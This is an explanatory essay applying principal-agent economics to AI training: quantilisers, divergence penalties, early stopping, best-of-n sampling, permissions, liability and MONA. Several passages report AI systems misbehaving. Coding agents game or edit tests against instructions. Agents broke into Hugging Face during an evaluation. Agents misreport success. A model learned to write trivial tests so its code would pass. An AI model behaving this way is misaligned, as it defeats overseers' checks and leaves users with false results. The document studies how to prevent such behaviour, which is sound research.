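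In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy gives a better guarantee than quantilising, provided there is an upper limit on how much good an action's unscored effects can do. He also shows that without this limit, only pure imitation of the base policy has a guarantee. The base policy may look harmless on average because large unscored harms and benefits cancel out, and a quantiliser may keep the harms while discarding the benefits.

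Carey then tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel far without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. Systems that maximised the score gamed it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The programs learned from limited samples of human play and could only approximate a true quantiliser, so the results are weak evidence against the theory, but they also give little support for the method.

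### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound is the base policy's expected harm divided by q, so it is useless if that harm is already large. With a base harm of 0.1 and q = 0.05, the bound is 2, which is no restriction if the worst possible harm is 1. Many coding agents already game their tests when they can't pass honestly, and a quantiliser that used such an agent as its base policy would have many gamed solutions to choose from.

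One reply is to choose a more careful base policy, for example by collecting demonstrations from people and removing the bad ones. The developer still has to show that the policy is safe. To be 95 per cent confident that disasters happen less than once in a thousand times, she would need about 3,000 trials without one. Safety can also conflict with usefulness. A base policy of lying on the floor is very safe for a robot, but even the best 5 per cent of the robot's actions under that policy won't clean a kitchen.

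Small risks can also add up. If people use the quantiliser in the example 1,000 times a day, it could cause an average of 20 disasters a day, compared with one under the base policy. The increase can be even larger when a harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose a flood happens only if a system both opens a valve and switches off an alarm. If the base policy does each of these one time in a thousand, independently, it causes a flood one time in a million. A quantiliser that makes the two choices separately with q = 0.05 may take each action up to 2 per cent of the time, so it could cause a flood 400 times as often as the base policy.

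The developer can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once to complete plans. That restores the factor of 20, but each step then stays much closer to ordinary behaviour, so the system improves less. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the harms from different steps are independent. That assumption is reasonable for a system that answers unrelated questions, but dangerous for an agent that could leave itself notes or gradually collect passwords.

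A further objection is that a quantiliser can't do anything very new. If the base policy would find a particular cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 finds it at most once in 50 million. The same restriction keeps it from finding unprecedented disasters, because it applies to good and bad outcomes alike.

### Penalties for moving away from the base policy

A penalty is less strict, since the system can move further from the base policy wherever the gain in score outweighs the penalty. RLHF usually uses the KL divergence to measure this distance.

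*Correlated Proxies* argues that this is the wrong distance, for two reasons. The first is that comparing actions can miss their long-term effects. In a simulation of diabetes care, the score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A system that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but over time the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy ends up in each situation and what it does there.

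The other reason is that a chi-squared penalty penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than a KL penalty does. Suppose a system does something 1 per cent of the time that the base policy does once in a million times. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies and comes to about 0.08. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, which is 10,000, and comes to about 100.

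With this distance the researchers can prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the score and the true reward under the base policy. Let P be the gain in score over the base policy and T the gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Then

T ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. If r is 0.8, P is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If the system had moved further to get the same gain in score, so that χ² was 4, the lower limit would be −0.25 and the true reward might have fallen. The theorem doesn't promise that a system can improve. It tells a developer who knows r when an apparent improvement must be real.

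The researchers tested the penalties on five tasks where ordinary training on the score led to gaming. In the traffic task, the score was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the slip roads so that motorway traffic could flow freely. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
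|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both kinds of penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The chi-squared penalty achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward for insulin, but only 11 per cent for pandemic restrictions. How much improvement is lost by staying close to the base policy depends on whether there is a good policy near it.

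These figures are favourable because the researchers tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a penalty. For chatbots, the advantage over the usual method was small. The two ways of comparing behaviour are the same for a single answer, because it doesn't lead to other situations, but they differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

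Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty, but chi-squared divergence is harder to evade. In the earlier example, the system escaped the KL penalty by making its high-scoring answers rarer and their scores more extreme, but the chi-squared divergence would have stayed at about 100 throughout. Even heavier tails would defeat chi-squared too, but it prevents this trick as long as the score has a finite variance under the base policy. The average score can then rise by at most the score's standard deviation under that policy times the square root of the divergence.

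Kwa and colleagues also suggest capping the score, as with the capped bonus, but the cap has to apply to each answer separately. If no answer can score more than 10, an answer that the system gives once in 100,000 times adds at most 0.0001 to the average. Capping the average score instead makes things worse. Once the average is near the cap, the system can gain only by moving back towards the base policy, and it can do this without becoming any more useful by very rarely giving an answer with an enormous score.

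### Knowing when to stop

Developers can also stop training before the true reward starts to fall, if they can tell when that will be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop from the angle between the score and the true reward, the same kind of angle that Baker used to measure distortion. At first, training moves behaviour in the direction that raises the score fastest. Eventually it reaches a limit on what is possible, such as being unable to clean a room more than once a day, and has to turn and follow that limit. After each turn, a step of the same size raises the score by less.

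Suppose the developer believes that the angle between the score and the true reward is at most θ. If the next step makes an angle φ with the direction of the score, it could make an angle as large as φ + θ with the direction of the true reward. Once that exceeds 90 degrees, the step might reduce the true reward. So she should stop as soon as

gain in score per unit of movement < sin θ × (gain per unit when moving straight towards the score).

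If θ is 30 degrees, she stops once the score is rising at less than half its full rate. For a score as bad as days saved in the kitchen, where θ was about 63 degrees, she would have to stop once it was rising at less than 89 per cent of the full rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, mostly grids and branching paths. They had constructed both rewards, so they knew the angle between them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training when any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even though most would still be rising.

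Outside a simulation, the developer has to estimate θ, for instance by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. Overestimating θ only makes her stop sooner than necessary, but if she underestimates it, the rule may not protect her at all. She also needs to know how often the system takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a large model.

### Tests on language models

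Developers can limit a language model's optimisation without retraining it by using a smaller n in best-of-n sampling. The chance that a particular answer appears among n attempts is at most n times its chance in a single attempt, so expected harm is at most n times that of the base policy. Choosing the best of 20 answers has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.05.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same rise and fall in true reward as Gao and colleagues did, and proves that the average true reward has at most one peak. A developer can therefore look for the n at which further selection stops helping. This requires measuring the true reward, but one round of measurements is enough. The paper suggests that a stronger AI judge could supply them, though errors in the judge's scores could then lead the developer to choose the wrong n.

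*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a penalty from the score of each answer that looks atypical, because a reward model is most reliable on the kind of answer the language model usually gives. On school mathematics problems, choosing by the reward model alone became less accurate when there were many answers to choose from, and the penalty prevented this. The decline was easy to see because anyone can check the answers to such problems. On other tasks, the best answer may be an unusual one, and the penalty would count against it.

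*Soft* selection usually picks one of the better candidates instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. With no selection, the robot safely completed 43.8 per cent of tasks. The better settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations, and the paper calls the method a "modest mitigation".

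OpenAI in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022 reported training language models with a KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues include in the standard formula for RLHF. According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, although it also keeps training stable. The companies' papers are about earlier chatbots, so we can't tell from them whether the same companies restrain their current agents in this way, or how tightly. Quantilisers seem to have no comparable record of use. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry in an online reference work, describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

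### Rivals who optimise harder

A principal who weakens incentives or limits optimisation may lose to a competitor who doesn't. In the example with 10 units of resources, a delegate that continued from (9, 1) to (9.9, 0.1) eliminated the principal's gain but scored higher than one that stopped at (9, 1). If customers see only the score, they will choose the developer whose system does them more harm. Similarly, a bank that caps its bonuses can lose its best salespeople to a bank that doesn't, even if those salespeople are harming customers.

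Restraint is worthwhile for a supplier if customers find out the true value soon enough to come back. It can also be worthwhile if the limit sacrifices little, as it did for insulin. When the harm appears years later or falls on somebody else, competition works against restraint, and the limit will probably last only if it also binds rivals, through regulation or an enforceable agreement. Marklund and colleagues list staying near a base policy and early stopping among the practical ways to avoid catastrophe, but accept that both reduce what an AI system can achieve. They regard reducing the risk without that sacrifice as an open problem.

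## Dividing tasks, restricting actions and assigning ownership

A weak bonus protects unscored work, but it also reduces effort on the scored work. In the later parts of their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom look for ways to avoid this loss by changing the job as well as the pay. The principal can give scored and unscored work to different people, forbid activities that compete for a delegate's time, or change who owns the assets the delegate works with.

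### Splitting the job

Suppose a school has two teachers who will each willingly work 30 hours a week for a salary. A bonus for test results would raise that to 40 hours each, but if the tests measure only basic skills and the teachers don't mind which kind of teaching they do, they would spend all their time on basic skills and none on thinking. The school therefore pays salaries and gets 60 hours to divide as it likes. If one teacher taught only basic skills and the other only thinking, the school could safely offer the bonus to the basic-skills teacher, who would have nothing else to neglect. It would then get 40 hours of basic skills and 30 of thinking.

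Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion in a model with two equally able workers and many small tasks. Each worker can shift hours freely between his tasks, so he must earn the same rate, α, on all of them. His risk premium on a task with noise variance n is ½rα²n. The premium for a high rate is therefore small on accurately measured tasks and large on noisy ones.

Suppose there are two accurate tasks with n = 1 and two noisy ones with n = 9, r is 1, and each worker's total effort equals his rate. If each worker takes one accurate task and one noisy one at a rate of 2, the premiums add up to 40. If one worker takes both accurate tasks at a rate of 3 and the other takes both noisy tasks at a rate of 1, total effort is the same but the premiums add up to 18. The noisy tasks get less effort in this example, but in the full model the principal fixes how much work each task needs, and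 the worker with the noisy tasks has a lighter load. So even identical workers should have different jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that two workers should never both earn a bonus on the same task, because both would want a premium for the same luck.

They concede that the model oversimplifies job design. It leaves out tasks that are less tiring when one person does both, which a principal would want to assign together. It also assumes that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another. If damp weather slows all plastering, a homeowner might do better to give two plasterers a room each so that she can compare them.

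A more basic limit is that some tasks cannot be separated. The contractor's decision to tile before the sealant dries both saves a day and risks a leak. The homeowner can hire a waterproofing specialist, but she can't hire one person to lay the tiles quickly and another to lay the same tiles patiently. At Bristol Eye Hospital, by contrast, new and follow-up appointments were separate tasks. A separate clinic for follow-ups might have protected them if managers could not borrow its staff to meet the target.

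### Forbidding the alternatives

A principal who can't reward a task can still encourage it by restricting the delegate's other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider side business that benefits only the delegate, and assume that the principal can ban it but can't limit how much of it the delegate does. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal calls more easily than a limit of 2 per cent of the day.

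An hour's work on the kitchen is worth p to the homeowner and earns the contractor α. He can also spend t hours of the day phoning other customers, which brings him v(t). He keeps calling until another minute on the phone would earn him no more than a minute on the kitchen, so v′(t) = α. In the model, allowing calls doesn't change his total hours, so for every hour he spends on the phone, she loses work worth p. The calls are worth allowing only if, over the t hours he chooses, they bring in an average of at least p per hour.

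Suppose p is £30 and v(t) = 40t − 5t².

| Hourly rate for the kitchen (α) | Hours on the phone | What the calls earn him | What the kitchen loses | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | £80 | £120 | Ban |
| £10 | 3 | £75 | £90 | Ban |
| £20 | 2 | £60 | £60 | Either |
| £30 | 1 | £35 | £30 | Allow |

If he is on a flat fee, banning the calls gives him four more hours a day to work on the kitchen, and he can spend some of them on the care that she can't measure. She may have to raise his fee by £80 to make up for the lost calls, but she is still £40 better off.

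The best rate in the model is

α = p / (1 + rσ²/s),

where σ² is the noise in the measure of his work and s is how many more hours he gives the kitchen for each extra pound. As the noise grows, the best rate falls towards zero and more side activities become worth banning. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore expect the most restrictions where performance is hardest to measure. They suggest that the rigid rules of a bureaucracy may be a sensible response to work that nobody can score, whereas a salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom during office hours. For the same reason, they expect people who work from home to depend more on performance pay.

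An activity's value is a poor guide to whether the principal should ban it. The more valuable of two side activities may be the one to ban, because the delegate would spend far too long on it.

The argument for giving well-paid delegates more freedom assumes that the measure is noisy but that improving it tends to improve the result. If the contractor earns a large bonus for days saved, more freedom gives him more ways to save days that make the kitchen worse.

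### Who should own the van

Proposition 2 of the 1991 paper concerns a delegate who divides his time between producing something to sell now and looking after an asset. A courier, for example, makes deliveries and maintains a van. The firm can count deliveries, but nobody can measure how much his maintenance adds to the van's value. Holmstrom and Milgrom call him an employee if the firm owns the van and an independent contractor if he owns it.

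If the firm owns the van, any bonus for deliveries leads the driver to stop maintaining it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the firm needs some deliveries and some maintenance, so it does best to pay him a fixed wage, as with the home contractor.

If the courier owns the van, he gains when it keeps its value. On a flat fee he would spend all his time maintaining it, so the firm has to pay him for deliveries as well. If it pays him their full value, he weighs deliveries against maintenance as the owner of the whole business would. The strong bonus doesn't lead him to neglect maintenance, which the firm doesn't measure, because owning the van gives him a strong reason to do that too.

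But he now bears risk, for which he wants a premium of

½r(α²σₓ² + σᵥ²),

where σₓ² is the noise in the measure of deliveries and σᵥ² is the variance in the van's value due to luck. A lower delivery rate reduces only the part that comes from deliveries.

Suppose t hours of either task are worth 12√t, and working T hours costs him ½(T − 8)², so he willingly works 8 hours. As an employee, he spends 4 hours on each task, for a surplus of 48. As an owner who earns the full value of his deliveries, he works about 10.6 hours, and the surplus is about 51.9 before subtracting the risk premium. If r is 1 and both variances are 2, the premium is 2 and ownership is still better. If the variance in the van's value is 8, he requires a premium of 4 for that risk alone, whatever the delivery rate, and employment is better. In general, employment becomes more attractive as either variance or the delegate's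 dislike of risk increases.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from electronics firms, some of which use their own employees to sell in some districts and independent representatives in others. *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (Anderson, 1985) studied 159 American sales districts of 13 manufacturers. The harder it was to evaluate a salesperson's performance, the more likely the firm was to use employees. Firms also tended to use employees where the job involved a lot of work besides selling.

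If the asset is customers' goodwill, the finding on evaluation fits Proposition 2, because poor sales records make strong commissions expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that it also fits their account of restrictions, since a firm may find it easier to stop its own employees from selling rival products. Anderson took the results as general support for transaction cost analysis, a different theory of why firms do some work in-house. The finding is evidence that measurement matters, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

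The contrast in pay is sharper in fast food. When *Ownership, Agency, and Wages* (Krueger, 1991) was written, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The paper found that company-owned restaurants paid assistant and shift managers 9 per cent more than franchised ones did, and full-time crew 2 per cent more. One explanation is that the companies pay more to make up for weaker supervision, because their managers gain less from supervising well, though the gap for crew is small.

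Franchisees can still damage things they don't own, such as the brand's reputation. A motorway restaurant whose customers rarely return can save money by cleaning less, and the other restaurants that share its name bear part of the loss.

### When an owner cuts costs

Ownership also gives a delegate the right to make changes without asking. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, apply this to a government choosing between running a service itself and hiring a private contractor. The contract covers the basic service but can't specify every change the manager might make.

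In their model, effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), and effort i on improving quality is worth β(i). Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. A private contractor can cut costs without permission, but he has to negotiate with the government to earn anything from an improvement, and they split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for both. The government can also replace him and still get some of the benefit of his ideas, so he bargains over only a share λ of the gains. The conditions below show where each manager stops adding effort, with a prime marking the change from a little more effort.

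| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public employee | ½λ(c′ − b′) = 1 | ½λβ′ = 1 |

The contractor ignores the damage b, so he cuts costs too far. The public employee puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving the service. Suppose effort e on cost cutting saves 4√e and does 3√e of damage. The contractor chooses e = 4. He saves 8, does damage of 6 and spends 4 on effort, for a net social loss of 2. A public employee with λ = 1 chooses e = 1/16, for a net gain of about 0.19. Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality can be higher or lower, because the contractor cuts costs further but also has at least as much reason to improve the service.

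Hart and colleagues conclude that the government should contract out refuse collection, where cutting costs does little harm to quality. They are much more doubtful about contracting out prisons. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. Contracts could specify meals and building standards, but they contained little about the quality of guards or exactly when guards could use force.

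Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two public prisons in the state reported 21 and 51. The private prison also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6 at the public ones. The prisons may have recorded incidents differently, and the state judged all three to be of high quality. At a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey, where a riot broke out in 1995, the company had hired former warehouse guards, as its contract allowed. It had also skimped on training in breach of the contract, which was partly a failure of enforcement. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that there was no systematic evidence on quality, and cite a survey of women's prisons in New Mexico that favoured the private one.

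Much stronger evidence comes from ambulances in Stockholm, where chance largely determines whether a patient gets a public or private crew. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that private ambulances cost less and did better on measures in the contract, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4 per cent higher risk of dying within three years, which the researchers estimate causes 420 extra deaths a year. They present evidence that the private firms saved money by using less qualified staff. Stockholm may simply have written a poor contract. IFN's *Procure Better*, a research project led by Tyrefors, examines whether stricter requirements and more expert buyers can solve the problem.

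In Swedish elderly care, by contrast, buying care from outside providers appears to have reduced deaths and injuries. Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2016) note in *Privatization and quality* that privatisation can encourage innovation, particularly when it comes with more competition. Families can also observe a care home for months and complain or move a relative, whereas ambulance patients can't compare providers.

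### Roles and permissions for AI agents

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compares personal AI agents with employees. These agents keep an account, a mailbox and a memory from one task to the next. In the model, the principal sets the agent's authority to use tools on a scale from 0 to 4. An agent with too little authority almost always fails tasks that need more, but the risk of an incident grows with the square of its authority, so raising authority from 1 to 4 makes the risk 16 times as large. The exact square is an assumption, but the trade-off exists for any agent that can send money or delete files.

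Bans are easier to enforce on software in one respect, because a developer can withhold the password, whereas a homeowner who forbids phone calls has to catch the contractor making them. But the ban works only if the developer has blocked every way of taking the forbidden action. Economists usually assume this in their models, but OpenAI failed to do it before the Hugging Face incident.

Zhong and colleagues found that removing write access to the tests stops coding agents from editing them but not from writing special answers for particular tests. The same lines of code that pass the test also fail the user, so no division of permissions can separate the two effects.

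The case for having one system do the work and another check it also differs from the case for separate teachers. A developer who needs more hours can run more copies of an agent, but an agent that controls both the work and the evidence can raise its score by changing the evidence. In Su's model, an agent that gets any reward for reporting success, and faces no check, reports success regardless of what happened.

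But a checker is also a delegate. It may approve bad work if developers reward it for agreeing with the worker, or invent faults if they reward it for finding them. Two copies of one model may also make the same mistakes or help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom list collusion among the activities bureaucracies try to limit, which suggests giving the checker its own access to the results and no private channel to the worker.

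Their argument about freedom implies that an agent should have the widest permissions where someone can verify its work. An agent that converts files might reasonably have access to thousands of copies, because a program can check every one. An agent that manages someone's correspondence is harder to assess, so it should have less power to act alone. Users may be tempted to do the opposite, because broad access is most convenient for open-ended jobs. If developers have trained an agent hard on a distorted score, its strong incentives are another reason to tighten its permissions.

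Su proposes that agents should gain or lose authority and computing resources according to their verified record. In a simulation, such a scheme cut the rate of gaming from 33 to 12 per cent, but Su had programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives. In an experiment with real language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating resources differently raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. The experiment is evidence that extra resources help, but not that agents behave better to earn them.

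### Who bears the loss

A courier who owns his van has a reason to look after it, because he loses money when it breaks down. An AI agent owns no such asset, and in Su's model the principal bears the risk of incidents. Giving the agent a bank account wouldn't create the same motive unless its training had made its behaviour depend on the balance.

The loss therefore falls on the customer who uses the agent, the developer who trained it, or an outsider such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. Liability can substitute for ownership by moving the loss to a person or company whose decisions affect it. A developer that saves money on testing while others bear the harm is in the same position as the private prison contractor, and stops cutting costs only where c′ = 1. If it also has to pay for the harm, it stops where c′ − b′ = 1, which is the best point for society.

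Holmstrom and Milgrom write in a footnote that when two parties' efforts are equally important and neither effort can be observed perfectly, the party whose effort is harder to measure should receive the remaining gains and losses. Customers can't easily see how carefully a developer trained its model, but logs can show which permissions a customer granted. This suggests that the developer should be liable for most of the remaining loss, and that a contract should set the customer's duties. The argument is weaker when the customer modifies the model or runs it without logs.

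Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer has £50 million and its agent has a one in a thousand chance of causing £10 billion of damage. The expected harm is £10 million, but the developer can expect to pay only £50,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance would provide more money for compensation, but it would improve the developer's conduct only if the insurer inspected the system and based the premium on what it found.

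Courts can make a developer pay only for harm that a claimant can prove the agent caused. Provable harm is another proxy that the developer can game, since it can reduce the damages it owes by keeping poor records as well as by preventing accidents. Presuming the developer at fault whenever required logs are missing would remove much of the benefit of keeping poor records.

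## Judging conduct, auditing and keeping the scoring unpredictable

A court needs proof of harm, but a principal often knows that work is poor long before she could prove it. She could promise a bonus that depends on her own opinion of the work, though no court can make her pay it.

### Bonuses that depend on an opinion

Suppose a landlord hires the same contractor every year to refit a flat. Good work is worth £10,000 more to her than ordinary work, and both of them can tell the difference. More effort makes good work more likely, so she promises him a bonus, b, if the work is good. When he has finished, she could save b by pretending to be dissatisfied, but he would never believe such a promise again.

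Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, work out how large a bonus he can believe in. If she expects the arrangement to earn her V(b) a year, and r is the rate at which she discounts future money, the years ahead are worth V(b)/r to her today. She keeps her promise only if

V(b)/r ≥ b.

The rate r is higher if she is impatient or if the relationship might end soon. If she discounts money by 3 per cent a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of selling up, r is a little over 8 per cent.

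In one of their examples, rescaled to these sums, the ideal bonus is the full £10,000, which gives the landlord an expected profit of £633 a year. If r is 5 per cent, that profit is worth about £12,700 today, more than the bonus, so the contractor can trust her to pay. If r is 7 per cent, it is worth only about £9,000, and the largest bonus he can trust her to pay is about £8,900. If r is 10 per cent, he can't trust her to pay any bonus. A contractor has similar reason to doubt a homeowner who renovates one kitchen in twenty years, unless other contractors will hear how she behaved.

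The landlord may also be able to use a formula, such as a bonus for finishing by an agreed date. A better formula can leave her worse off, because she loses less by breaking her promise. If the contractor stops trusting her, she can pay by the formula from then on.

The table gives results from the same model with r set at 8 per cent. The effect of effort on the finishing date varies from job to job, in ways that the contractor can see but the landlord can't. The formula's distortion is the variance of that effect across jobs.

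| What the landlord can use | Bonus for good work | Bonus for the date | Expected profit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her opinion only | £6,940 | none | £555 |
| Her opinion and a poor formula (distortion 4) | £7,320 | £540 | £585 |
| Her opinion and a fair formula (distortion 0.9) | none | £5,260 | £239 |

The poor formula would lose money by itself, so she can't fall back on it. Adding a small bonus for the date makes the relationship slightly more valuable to her, which makes her larger promise more credible. The fair formula is profitable by itself, so the contractor knows she would lose little by cheating him. He therefore doesn't believe any promise she makes, and she earns less than half of what she would have if the formula had not existed. A nearly perfect formula would do better than all three arrangements.

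Baker and colleagues give examples that fit this theory. Workers at Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, earned about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses came to about half the company's profit before tax and bonuses, so the company could have gained a lot by withholding them. But its workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average, and the company would have lost much more if they had stopped trusting it. At IBM, employees grew sceptical of the company's unwritten promise of lifetime employment as its prospects worsened in the early 1990s. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since a company in IBM's position might cut jobs whatever its employees believed.

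The landlord in this model judges the work correctly, but real supervisors often misjudge it and may favour people they like. Baker and colleagues also consider a supervisor whose opinion is itself distorted. Workers can then concentrate on whatever the supervisor notices and approves of, so the best contract relies less on opinion and more on the formula.

Lenient ratings weaken the incentive to work carefully, even when the supervisor has no favourites. She has little reason to give anyone a bad rating, because she must work beside her staff and the company pays the bonuses. Suppose careful work raises the chance of a £1,000 bonus from 20 to 80 per cent under a strict supervisor, but from 85 to 95 per cent under a lenient one. Careful work then adds £600 to the expected bonus under the strict supervisor but only £100 under the lenient one, although the company pays out more under the lenient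 one.

An employer can limit both leniency and broken promises by committing to pay out a fixed sum and letting the supervisor decide only how to divide it. The employer then saves nothing by calling good work bad, and the supervisor can't be generous to everybody. But each worker gains when a colleague looks worse, which is a problem where workers need to help one another. Fixing the sum also doesn't prevent favouritism.

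### Duties of loyalty and care

Courts can also judge conduct that nobody specified in advance. Under the common law, people who act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers and buying agents, owe that person duties of care and loyalty. A builder normally owes a duty of care but not this duty of loyalty.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that loyalty requires a delegate to interpret instructions by reasonably inferring what the principal wants. He may not profit personally from her transactions, help the other side, compete with her or use her confidential information for his own purposes. If the homeowner hires a buying agent to choose a boiler and he secretly takes a commission from the manufacturer, he has broken his duty even if their contract never mentions commissions.

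She therefore doesn't have to anticipate every trick. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who defend vague standards for the same reason. A taxpayer can arrange his affairs to fall just outside a precise rule, but he can't be as sure of escaping a standard that a judge will interpret later.

Because the duties are vague, the parties may need expert witnesses to establish what a careful builder would have done, and that can cost more than a badly grouted wall is worth. The duties are most useful when the sums are large, the breach is serious and the principal finds out about it.

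Kolt thinks an AI agent needs an overarching duty of loyalty too, because no user can write instructions for every situation. He notes that users can't take loyalty for granted, since the companies that develop these agents have commercial interests of their own. But he argues that the usual ways of enforcing the duty work badly on software. A fine won't deter an agent unless its developers have trained it to value money, and that would create the conflict of interest the law is meant to prevent. Dismissing an agent may be too expensive if a business depends on it. People can't easily supervise a system that works much faster than they do, and AI supervisors may have the same faults as the agents they watch.

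He also argues that incentives address the wrong problem, because AI agents often lack competence rather than motivation. That is true of a customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case, but not of the agents that broke into Hugging Face or the coding agents that changed tests after being told not to.

Some of Kolt's proposals apply the duty of loyalty to the agent's design. An agent might have to disclose conflicts of interest, or explain how its actions serve the user and be presumed disloyal if it can't. He adds that developers should not aim for single-minded loyalty to the user, because it can hurt outsiders. These standards are reasonable, but training an agent to meet them requires a person or program to judge whether each action was loyal.

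### Scoring conduct when the delegate knows more

Judging a delegate's actions directly makes his pay depend less on luck, but it can stop him from using what he knows. Suppose plaster dries in one day in half of all kitchens and in three days in the other half, and the contractor can tell which by touch. Each day's wait costs the homeowner £200, and tiling over wet plaster does £3,000 of damage.

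If she pays him to follow a fixed rule, the best one is to wait three days every time, at a cost of £600. If he used his knowledge instead, he would wait two days on average, at a cost of £400. To get him to do that, she has to make his pay depend on the consequences, including any damage. He then bears the risk of damage that was not his fault, and if he wants more than £200 a job for bearing that risk, the fixed rule is cheaper.

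The economist Michael Raith analysed this trade-off in *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (2008) and found that combining the two kinds of score is generally best. Pay for inputs exposes the delegate to less risk, while pay for output gives him a reason to use his knowledge. Conduct should get more weight when the delegate can game the outcome, for instance by hiding the damp until he has left.

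The homeowner could also judge conduct without a rule. The contractor could explain why this plaster needs only one day, and she could approve or refuse. That regains some of the benefit of his knowledge, provided she can follow the explanation.

### Approving each step before seeing the result

A training method for AI systems uses approval in much this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. Training favours the action with the highest value of

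reward now + expected total of all later rewards.

MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in their place:

reward now + approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. She has to make it without seeing what the action leads to.

The difference matters when a delegate takes an early step that makes later gaming possible. Suppose the contractor recommends his cousin as the building inspector on Monday, then skips the waterproofing on Thursday, and the cousin passes the work. If the contractor learned as an AI system does in ordinary training, Monday's recommendation would get credit for Thursday's success, and he would learn to recommend the cousin. Under MONA, his reward for the recommendation depends only on what the homeowner thinks of it on Monday. Even if she doesn't suspect a plot, training gives him no reason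 to prefer the cousin as long as she sees no special merit in him.

Farquhar and colleagues call this a *multi-step reward hack*, a scheme that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step.

The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It got a high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers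 had kept back. With MONA and exactly the same scores, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. The result held across ten training runs for each method. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected how it learned.

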